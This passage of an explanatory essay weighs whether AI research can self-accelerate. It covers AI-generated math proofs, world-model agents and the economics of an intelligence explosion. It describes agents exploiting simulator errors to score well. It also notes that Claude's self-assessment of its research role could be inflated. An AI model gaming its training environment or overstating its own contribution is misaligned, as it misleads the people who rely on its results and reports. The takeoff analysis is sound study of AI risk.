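A commenter on the post suggested imagining immortal people who think 10,000 times faster than we do, copy themselves at will and share everything they learn. One of them could do a century of thinking in under four days. Dearnaley agreed that cheap, fast AI of roughly human ability could transform the world, but doubted whether progress would then keep accelerating.

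Another reader objected, much as Yudkowsky does, that predicting a physics paper very accurately might require more knowledge of physics than its author has. The model may need that knowledge, but there is no reason to expect its film of a human researcher to reveal anything a human researcher wouldn't know.

Dearnaley's argument seems to limit how far a takeoff could go more than it prevents one from starting. A company with a million simulated researchers of ordinary competence wouldn't need a genius to speed up its work. The problems of fake discoveries, limited thinking and testing are more serious for the whiteboard film, because they apply even if the researcher on screen is only average.

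### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

Soon after publishing the post, Dearnaley added an exception for mathematics, and perhaps coding, where a computer can check answers quickly and reliably. A system can then generate many attempts, keep the correct ones and learn from them, possibly until it is far better than any person. He thought we might have vastly superhuman AI mathematicians long before comparable AI scientists.

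Nearly three years later, AI's most striking new results are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, in fields from number theory to statistical physics. That is about one family for every eleven problems, though this isn't quite a success rate, because OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish.

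Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's claim that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. So the model reasoned at length in text, as in the reply about thinking before rendering, and did not generate film.

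OpenAI's staff may have contributed more than this suggests. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented earlier results in August, said that the AI had generated the mathematical arguments but that people had helped prepare the manuscripts. But the model may also have done more than answer questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the October problems, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had come up with them itself. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

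### Has anyone checked the proofs?

Independent verification is only partial so far. OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the manuscripts. Some are very hard to read, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop.

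Mathematicians found errors quickly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others to repair or clarify them (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

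Even a proof that passes in Lean needs some human checking. The same internal model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, with a written paper and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important.

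Outsiders cannot check some claims at all. In late October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it.

Together, this is much better evidence than a plausible-looking whiteboard. If Sutherland is right, the model has solved many open problems, even if dozens of the manuscripts are wrong.

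### Simulation or training on correct answers?

These proofs would strongly support the simulation route if OpenAI's model found them simply by predicting what mathematicians would write. They would be much weaker evidence for it if the model found them because OpenAI had rewarded it for being correct, since nobody rewards a film model for correct formulas.

OpenAI hasn't said how it trained the model, even in its October announcement, but it almost certainly started from an existing model and trained it further. Rai reports that training began on 28 August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents reached their Navier–Stokes solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after it launched the first of them. The model was therefore working on the problem within about five days of the start of its training. A large model normally takes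 much longer than that to learn to predict text from scratch.

Developers often use further training for *reinforcement learning*, in which a system produces attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025) reports that an earlier OpenAI model, which achieved a gold-medal score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, drew on advances in reinforcement learning. The 2026 model very likely did too. But this evidence is circumstantial, and it doesn't show how OpenAI scored the attempts or how much the scoring depended on Lean.

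It is also unclear whether the model had seen related work before it produced the Navier–Stokes result. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on related problems, had put drafts of his work into OpenAI's coding tool. Willison quotes him as saying that he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. Infobae reports that OpenAI denies having accessed his data or used his ideas. If the model had seen the drafts, its solution would be weaker evidence that it can discover things, but this wouldn't explain hundreds of results on other problems.

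Supporters of the simulation route can point out that a proof checker doesn't seem to have been needed to find the proofs. In the Navier–Stokes case, a different model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours on the Lean version after the agents had found their solution. More than half of the October results have no Lean version. The model that found the proofs also presumably learned most of its mathematics from human-written text, and its output looks like the work of mathematicians, so it could be described as a simulator that contains a very good mathematician.

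But an accurate simulation of mathematicians would fail about as often as mathematicians do, and they don't usually settle an open problem in three hours. Something moved the model away from what people typically write and towards what is true. The obvious candidate is training that rewards correct answers, which would have that effect even if nobody ran a checker on the answers afterwards.

Predicting human text probably gave the model its starting point, and training on correct answers probably produced most of the improvement after that. Testing the same network on the same 4,000 problems before and after the later stage of training would settle this, but nobody has published such a comparison. Greater scale and the hours of reasoning before each answer could also explain some of the improvement.

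In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues argue that language models are too unreliable for much mathematical research. They address this by having the models write proofs directly in Lean, which automatically rejects flawed proofs. This is like generating many versions of the whiteboard film and checking each one, with an almost ideal checker.

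The whiteboard film was supposed to produce a training method, and no software can verify a training method the way Lean verifies a proof. Each test requires a training run, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Developers can still reward an AI system for methods that pass such tests, but they would have little reason to make the system generate film of the researcher.

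## Can a world simulator be turned into an agent?

A film model could help with AI research without simulating a researcher. A separate agent could practice inside it, as pilots do in flight simulators. Ha and Schmidhuber's shooting-game agent learned to play this way in 2018, and newer experiments have extended the idea to models trained on ordinary video.

A world simulator can be turned into an agent, but in every successful case the developers added things that a film model doesn't have. Nearly all the successes so far are in physical tasks or video games.

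### Planning and practice

Engineers have two standard ways to get good actions out of a simulator. In planning, the agent consults the simulator every time it has to act:

1. Propose many possible sequences of actions.
2. Simulate each sequence.
3. Score the simulated results against the goal.
4. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence.
5. Look at what really happened and start again.

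A pool player does something like this when she imagines several shots and picks the one that leaves the balls in the best position. She has to plan again after each shot because the real balls never stop exactly where she imagined.

The alternative is to train a *policy*, a rule that turns what the agent sees into what it does next:

1. Start the simulator in a realistic situation.
2. Let the policy choose actions, and simulate their results.
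3. Score the results.
4. Adjust the policy so that it chooses the more successful actions more often.
5. Repeat this many times, then use the policy in the real world.

Training a policy is like practising a shot until it takes no thought. Most of the computation happens in advance, so a policy suits robots that have to react quickly better than planning, which takes time before every action.

### What a film model lacks

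Neither method works with an unmodified film model, which lacks four things:

- *Actions as input.* A film model accepts a request such as "a robot picks up a cup". A planner needs to find out what happens if the gripper moves four centimetres to the left.
- *A score.* Nothing in a film model measures whether the cup ended up in the right place.
- *Speed.* A planner may need thousands of simulations before each movement.
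- *Accuracy about interventions.* A film model learns what usually follows what in recordings, which can differ from what an action causes.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) give an example of the last problem in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They tested Oasis, a model that simulates the building game Minecraft. After a player placed a few blocks, Oasis soon filled in large structures that the player had never built. People who place a few blocks in recorded games probably do tend to keep building, so the structures would be a reasonable prediction of how a recording continues, but placing a few blocks doesn't itself create large structures.

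Actions seem to be the easiest of the four to add. Hafner and colleagues trained a Minecraft model on 2,541 hours of video but gave it the player's mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of those hours. The model got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of accuracy and 100% on another. In a separate test, they provided actions only for the game's main world, and the model still got 76% to 80% of the benefit in two other worlds that look quite different. This helps the film argument because it suggests a model can learn most of what it needs from footage that has no record of actions.

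### Moving a cup

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a clear example of planning. It is one of LeCun's JEPA models, which predict compact descriptions instead of pictures. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video. They then taught an added network to predict the effects of actions, using less than 62 hours of robot arm video that included failures and had no scores.

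The planner scores movements using a photograph of the desired result. It proposes random movements, simulates them and checks how close each predicted description is to that of the photograph. It then tries new movements similar to the best ones, and repeats this ten times before the arm moves. In two labs that the training data didn't include, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations without planning, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Each lab made only ten attempts per object, so these numbers are rough.

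Assran and colleagues also ran the planner with Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA that they had trained further on robot recordings. In one of the labs, the two compared as follows:

| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per movement | 800 | 8,000 |
| Planning time per movement | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reaches the target position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasps a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasps a box | 20% | 20% |
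| Picks up and places a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Picks up and places a box | 0% | 50% |

Each simulation took about 150 times as long with Cosmos. Placing an object took up to 18 movements, so the robot would have spent over an hour planning how to move a cup and still failed. A gap this large is hard to dismiss, even though LeCun is one of the researchers behind the comparison and Cosmos has improved since. A commercial film model would be expensive to use this way. At Google's price for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 800 one-second clips for each of 18 movements would cost about $1,000.

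V-JEPA 2 had help with the difficult part of planning, though. In this comparison it planned only one movement ahead. To get it to place an object, the researchers also gave it photographs of two intermediate stages, first with the object in the gripper and then with it near its destination. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that longer plans are harder, because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

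### Diamonds from recorded play

Hafner and colleagues used practice in simulation to train Dreamer 4, an agent that looks for diamonds in Minecraft. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get one, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, because they have to make a series of tools first. An earlier version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds by playing the real game for up to 100 million steps, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Dreamer 4 learned only from 2,541 hours of other people's play, in three phases:

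1. A world model learned to predict the next frames from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The developers labelled the moments when players completed any of 20 tasks. The system learned to imitate the players on each task and to predict when a task was complete.
3. The policy practised inside the world model, and training favoured actions that led to more predicted reward.

The researchers then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 one-hour attempts. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent that only imitated players, built on a general model trained on images and text, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had found diamonds. However, the researchers gave the agent the subtasks in order, so it didn't have to work out that it needed a pickaxe.

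Dreamer 4's world model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play. This is enough because the policy is trained on short stretches of simulated play, with an estimate of the reward that would follow each one, and receives real frames when it plays the real game. An agent can therefore get a lot out of a simulator that couldn't keep one long film scene consistent. This makes a film a somewhat odd milestone. It requires hours of consistency, which this kind of agent doesn't need, and it doesn't test whether the model responds correctly to actions, which the agent depends on.

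### Robots that generate a film of their next move

The best evidence for the film argument here is DreamZero, a robot controller made from an ordinary video generator. Ye, Ge and colleagues (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026) took a 14-billion-parameter model that turns images into video and trained it further on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating a two-armed robot. Given an instruction, DreamZero generates a short video of the robot carrying it out, together with the movements that would produce that video. As the robot moves, the system replaces the generated frames with real ones from the camera and continues from there.

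DreamZero averaged 62.2% progress on familiar tasks with new objects in new places, compared with 27.4% for the best rival built on a model of images and text. On ten tasks missing from its training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5%, compared with 16.3%. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. In a test on a different robot, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but completed only 22.5% of them.

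Larger video models produced better videos and better robot behaviour. Most failures came from errors in the video, because the robot did whatever the video showed. If this continues, progress in video generation will lead fairly directly to progress in robots. Speed also looks like a problem engineers can solve. Ye and colleagues cut the time to generate each set of movements from 5.7 seconds to 0.15, partly by using faster chips.

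But DreamZero doesn't compare plans or score their results. The videos it generates show competent work because competent people operated the robot in its training recordings. What it does is therefore closer to conditioning than to planning, and it can't be expected to find a method much better than those the operators used.

*Action Images* (2026) describes a robot system that doesn't even have a separate output for movements. It represents the robot's movements as pictures, so the video model can generate them along with the scene. The system does well when it plans a whole movement in advance, but its developers haven't finished a version that adjusts during the movement, so it is not yet a full agent.

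### Who sets the tasks?

A generated world doesn't come with goals or scores. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) used language models to supply both. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini that plays video games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. One Gemini model suggests a task that the agent could probably do from where it is standing. Another scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

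The researchers tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent improved over successive rounds until it scored above 50 on every task, and it beat the human players it was compared with on some. The SIMA Team reports that the agent could also improve itself in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4. Google said Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and only simulates the results of the agent's actions, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*.

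This is a kind of self-improvement, but the agent's skill in a game improves while the language models that set and mark the tasks stay the same. It also requires training on actions. Without that training, the smaller Gemini model completed only 3.2% of the game tasks and the larger one 7.0%, despite their broad knowledge of the world. Understanding a scene well enough to describe it evidently wasn't enough to act in it, although further training closed much of the gap.

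### Genie 4 and the game of draughts

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Users describe a world or supply a picture, move around in the world with a keyboard, and change the weather or add characters by typing while it runs. The Indian Express reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Its worlds drift more noticeably after several complicated edits, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page.

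Other models do the planning. According to the Belarusian technology site kv.by, Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the frames, breaks a goal into steps, checks whether each step has happened and revises the plan if the user interferes. This loop is most of what an agent needs. But Gemini controls the scene from outside. It can make a vase fall by prompting Genie to show it falling, whereas an agent inside the scene would have to push it.

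The same distinction matters for DeepMind's robot demonstration. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, wrote a detailed plan for a task and passed the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while Genie generated the scene. SMARTmania's *Genie 4* reports that together they simulated Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo playing draughts. ynet's *כמו במטריקס, רק באמת* describes the purpose as testing physical situations in a virtual room before trying them in the real world. None of these accounts mentions a real robot playing the game.

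A caption such as "Apollo picks up the black piece" describes a result but not the joint movements needed to achieve it. Given that caption, a good video model should show Apollo picking up the piece, even if the real robot's fingers are too clumsy to grip it. So the demonstration shows that Gemini can direct a coherent scene, but it is weak evidence that a real robot could carry out the plan. Testing that would require Genie to take the robot's actual motor commands as input and predict when they fail.

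DeepMind calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". According to the abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, this is because such worlds would provide an unlimited curriculum for training agents. This claim is more modest than premise 2 of the film argument, because it treats the simulator as a way to train a general intelligence without claiming that the simulator is one.

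TechRadar replies that an agent trained with inaccurate physics may become "very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation". This is a more serious problem for skills that require exact physics, such as gripping a draughts piece, than for finding a door. SIMA 2 learned in video games and could still find its way around photorealistic worlds. Generating unlimited worlds also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep learning new skills, because a million generated streets mostly teach it to move along streets.

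DeepMind expects progress to come from "hybrid world models", which would combine the reasoning of code and language models with visual simulation. On this view, a better video model is only part of what DeepMind needs.

### Profiting from the simulator's mistakes

An agent that trains in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which is called *model exploitation*. Ha and Schmidhuber saw this in their shooting game, in which monsters throw fireballs and the player scores by staying alive. One agent trained in the simulation found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived for about 2,090 steps in the simulation but only about 190 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random.

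Adding more randomness to the simulation reduced the problem by making its errors harder to rely on. An agent trained this way survived for about 920 steps in the simulation and 1,090 in the real game.

Such errors matter much more when a planner searches for the plan with the best score. Suppose it compares 800 plans that are equally good in reality, and the simulator's errors change each score at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top-scoring plan will seem about 3.2 points better than it is, or about 4.9 points better if there are a million plans. Choosing the best score from a million versions of events therefore in effect selects the most favourable error, whereas a film audience sees only one version and may not notice a small mistake in it.

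Developers have several ways to limit this. Hafner and colleagues penalised Dreamer 4's policy for moving too far from what human players did. They also trained its world model on ordinary play, without extra weight on successful games, because a model trained on too many successes will predict success too often. Assran and colleagues limited each robot movement to about 13 centimetres, since larger ones were rare in the training data. Measures like the penalty and the movement limit keep the agent close to what people have already done. That is fine for moving cups, but it is a serious restriction for research, which aims to find something nobody has tried.

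### How quickly errors add up

Small errors can also ruin a long simulation, because each prediction builds on the ones before it. Suppose a simulator has a 99% chance of getting each second right, and one mistake spoils everything after it. The chance that the whole simulation is right is then

after two minutes: 0.99<sup>120</sup> ≈ 30%

after 90 minutes: 0.99<sup>5,400</sup> ≈ 3 in a trillion trillion

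To have an even chance of getting through 90 minutes without a mistake, the simulator would need to be about 99.987% reliable per second, which means about one mistake every two hours.

In practice, a simulator's errors tend to cluster in difficult moments, such as collisions, rather than occur independently, so it may handle ten quiet minutes better than two seconds of a car crash. Some errors are harmless, such as a curtain changing colour while a robot carries a cup. Others correct themselves, as when a simulated marble rolls down the wrong side of a bowl but still comes to rest at the bottom.

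An agent can also check its predictions against reality. DreamZero replaces its generated frames with real ones after each set of movements, and Ye and colleagues say this eliminates compounding error. The 90-minute calculation therefore matters much less for a robot than for a film. But the method works only if the agent can observe the real world often and recover from a bad step. It wouldn't help an agent choose between two large training runs whose results each took three months to arrive.

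### Why people would turn tools into agents

Developers could keep a simulator as a tool and leave all the decisions to people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that they won't, for two reasons. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to decide, so its owners will outcompete people who use tools. Agents should also understand things better, because they can choose what data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiments to run.

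Filmmakers already feel some of this pressure. After reviewing 64 versions of one shot, a director will want software that can choose the best one and rewrite the prompt for the next. The maker of the Hodgson film gave much of that work to a language model. The pressure is stronger with robots, because nobody can approve a new set of movements several times a second.

The argument gives good reason to think that people will want an agent, but not that they can build one, because demand doesn't make a search shorter or a simulator more accurate. The agent abilities that users add to a film tool are also mainly for making films. Most of these abilities currently come from language models, which can already act as agents without a film model. A company that wants an automated AI researcher therefore has little reason to start with a video generator.

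### What this would speed up

Simulated practice is most useful when real practice is slow, expensive or dangerous. A self-driving car can't practise near-collisions with children on a real street. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* says that Waymo, the self-driving car company, adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator. The article considers two minutes short for a long training run, but ynet points out that it is enough for particular tasks, such as teaching a robot to walk among people.

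AI research gains less from this kind of simulation. A coding agent can use a real computer, which is fast, cheap and exact, so it doesn't need a simulated one. The slow and expensive part of AI research is testing new methods in large training runs, and a video model can't predict the result of a run from how the run looks.

The skills that agents learn in simulated worlds may not carry over to research, either. After its training in virtual worlds, SIMA 2 scored about 8% lower on a coding test than the Gemini model it started from, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower on science questions. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, and better training might avoid them, but the training didn't make SIMA 2 a better programmer. Robots trained in simulation could still speed up AI indirectly by building chip factories and data centres, though that would be much slower than software improving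 software.

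## What does self-accelerating takeoff require, and how far has it come?

Premise 4 of the film argument is that AI research done by AI accelerates itself. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also outdo them at designing machines. It would design a better machine, which would design an even better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find.

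A miner who spends her profits on more diggers faces the same problem. Her output keeps growing only if the new diggers add more than is lost as the seam thins.

### More researchers against harder problems

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied this race in 2025, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, with a growth model that economists use for research in general:

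growth rate of A = c × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

- *A* is software efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. If a new training method produces an equally good model with half the computing power, *A* has doubled.
- *R* is research input, which means the work of human researchers and, later, AI ones.
- *λ* says how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work.
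- *β* says how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.
- *c* is a constant.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next.

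The ratio λ/β is called *r*, the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. If β is 1, each doubling takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before:

| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | All doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 20 times the first | No limit |
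| 1.0 | As long as the last | 10 times the first | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 5.8 times the first | 7.7 times the first |
| 1.9 | 0.54 times as long as the last | 2.2 times the first | 2.2 times the first |

As the last column shows, the model reaches infinite efficiency in a finite time if *r* stays above 1. Real software can't, so the model can describe the start of a takeoff but not its end. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its efficiency by using the rest.

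Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first takes six months, all ten take about three years at an *r* of 1.2 and about ten years at 0.8. But if automation cuts the first doubling to one month, all ten take less than two years even at 0.8. Takeoff can therefore be rapid without being self-accelerating, if AI speeds up research enough at the start.

A takeoff can also be self-accelerating without being very rapid. If *r* is 1.2 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first.

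### How large is r?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Those values would be enough for acceleration, but the paper notes that this evidence relies on limited data and simplified models.

Under steady growth, one can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives an *r* of 1, the borderline case.

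Small disagreements about the data move the answer a long way. Other estimates that they list put the growth of software efficiency anywhere from 1.5 to 10 times a year. If research input triples each year, those two figures imply an *r* of 0.4 and 2.1:

ln 1.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.4 and ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1

The lower figure covers only the first stage of training, in small models, while the higher one covers the whole process of making a model, so they don't measure quite the same thing. The growth of research input is uncertain too. Nobody can currently say with much confidence whether the true value is above or below 1.

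Even a good historical estimate might not apply once AI does the research. It would describe a period when the number of human researchers grew along with their supply of chips, but after automation an AI company might suddenly have a thousand times as many researchers and hardly any more chips.

### Would research run out of computing power?

AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think, and experiments use chips. If AI provides a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of them may have to wait for chips.

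In economics, the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips with more thought, for instance by designing smaller and better experiments. If σ is below 1, they can't, and the shortage eventually stops progress from accelerating.

Suppose research starts by depending equally on thinking and computing power, and AI then supplies ten times as much thinking. With a σ of 0.5, research effort rises by a factor of 1.8, and even unlimited thinking could only double it. With a σ of 2.58, the same tenfold increase raises research effort by a factor of 4.6, and more thinking can keep raising it without limit.

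Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give a σ of 2.58, which would make a software-only takeoff plausible.

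But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

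The two answers are about as far apart as they could be, and the data can't show which is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of the computing it used to train models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the results, because the method compares each company with itself over time, but if the ratio changed a lot, both values of σ could be wrong.

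Chips could also hold progress back because many past improvements in training methods worked much better in large models than in small ones. If this continues, AI researchers might invent methods that are of little use until someone builds a bigger data centre. However, developers may have found methods that suit large models because those were the models they expected to build. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for other methods, and nobody knows how many exist.

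### How much must each improvement help?

Eth and Davidson's model describes what happens after AI has taken over all the research. AI currently does part of it, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition can be written as

r × (gain in research effort per point) × (points gained from better software) > 1

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that increasing software efficiency by a factor of about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. With an *r* of 1, each point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

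They estimate the actual gain at around 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point (4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09). The fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, so the loop looked too weak to sustain itself over that period.

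This conclusion depends heavily on *r*, though. If *r* is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls to about 8% per point, which is below 9%. The gain per point is also probably rising, since a slightly better model helps more once models are good enough to do whole tasks. Whitfill co-authored all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad progress. AI might get extremely good at tasks that a computer can check, including many in AI research, while improving slowly at everything else. The loop could then accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy. That would be a strange takeoff, and it would further weaken the link with films, which are hard to check automatically.

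### How much AI research does AI do?

By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to an index Anthropic published in September. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

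To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, such as Slack messages, and grouped them into categories, with 378 in the most detailed tier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then examined how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The result would be inflated if Claude overrated its own role.

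Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If those tasks had taken 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people still have to supervise the work, or larger, because AI also speeds up many of the other tasks.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

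OpenAI's researchers use these agents a lot. A chart from the company, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would be $150,000 per researcher. This spending is good evidence that OpenAI finds the agents useful, but it doesn't measure research output.

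Measures of output have problems too. Anthropic said its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder noted that the real gain in productivity was unclear. A researcher who can produce eight times as much code may use it to run more experiments of little value.

### Is progress already faster?

The best evidence so far comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to private data and interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's staff wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

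METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress went from one unit a year to two, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the extra unit. METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, which would otherwise be the obvious explanation.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make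 its recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Outsiders can't easily judge which reading is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

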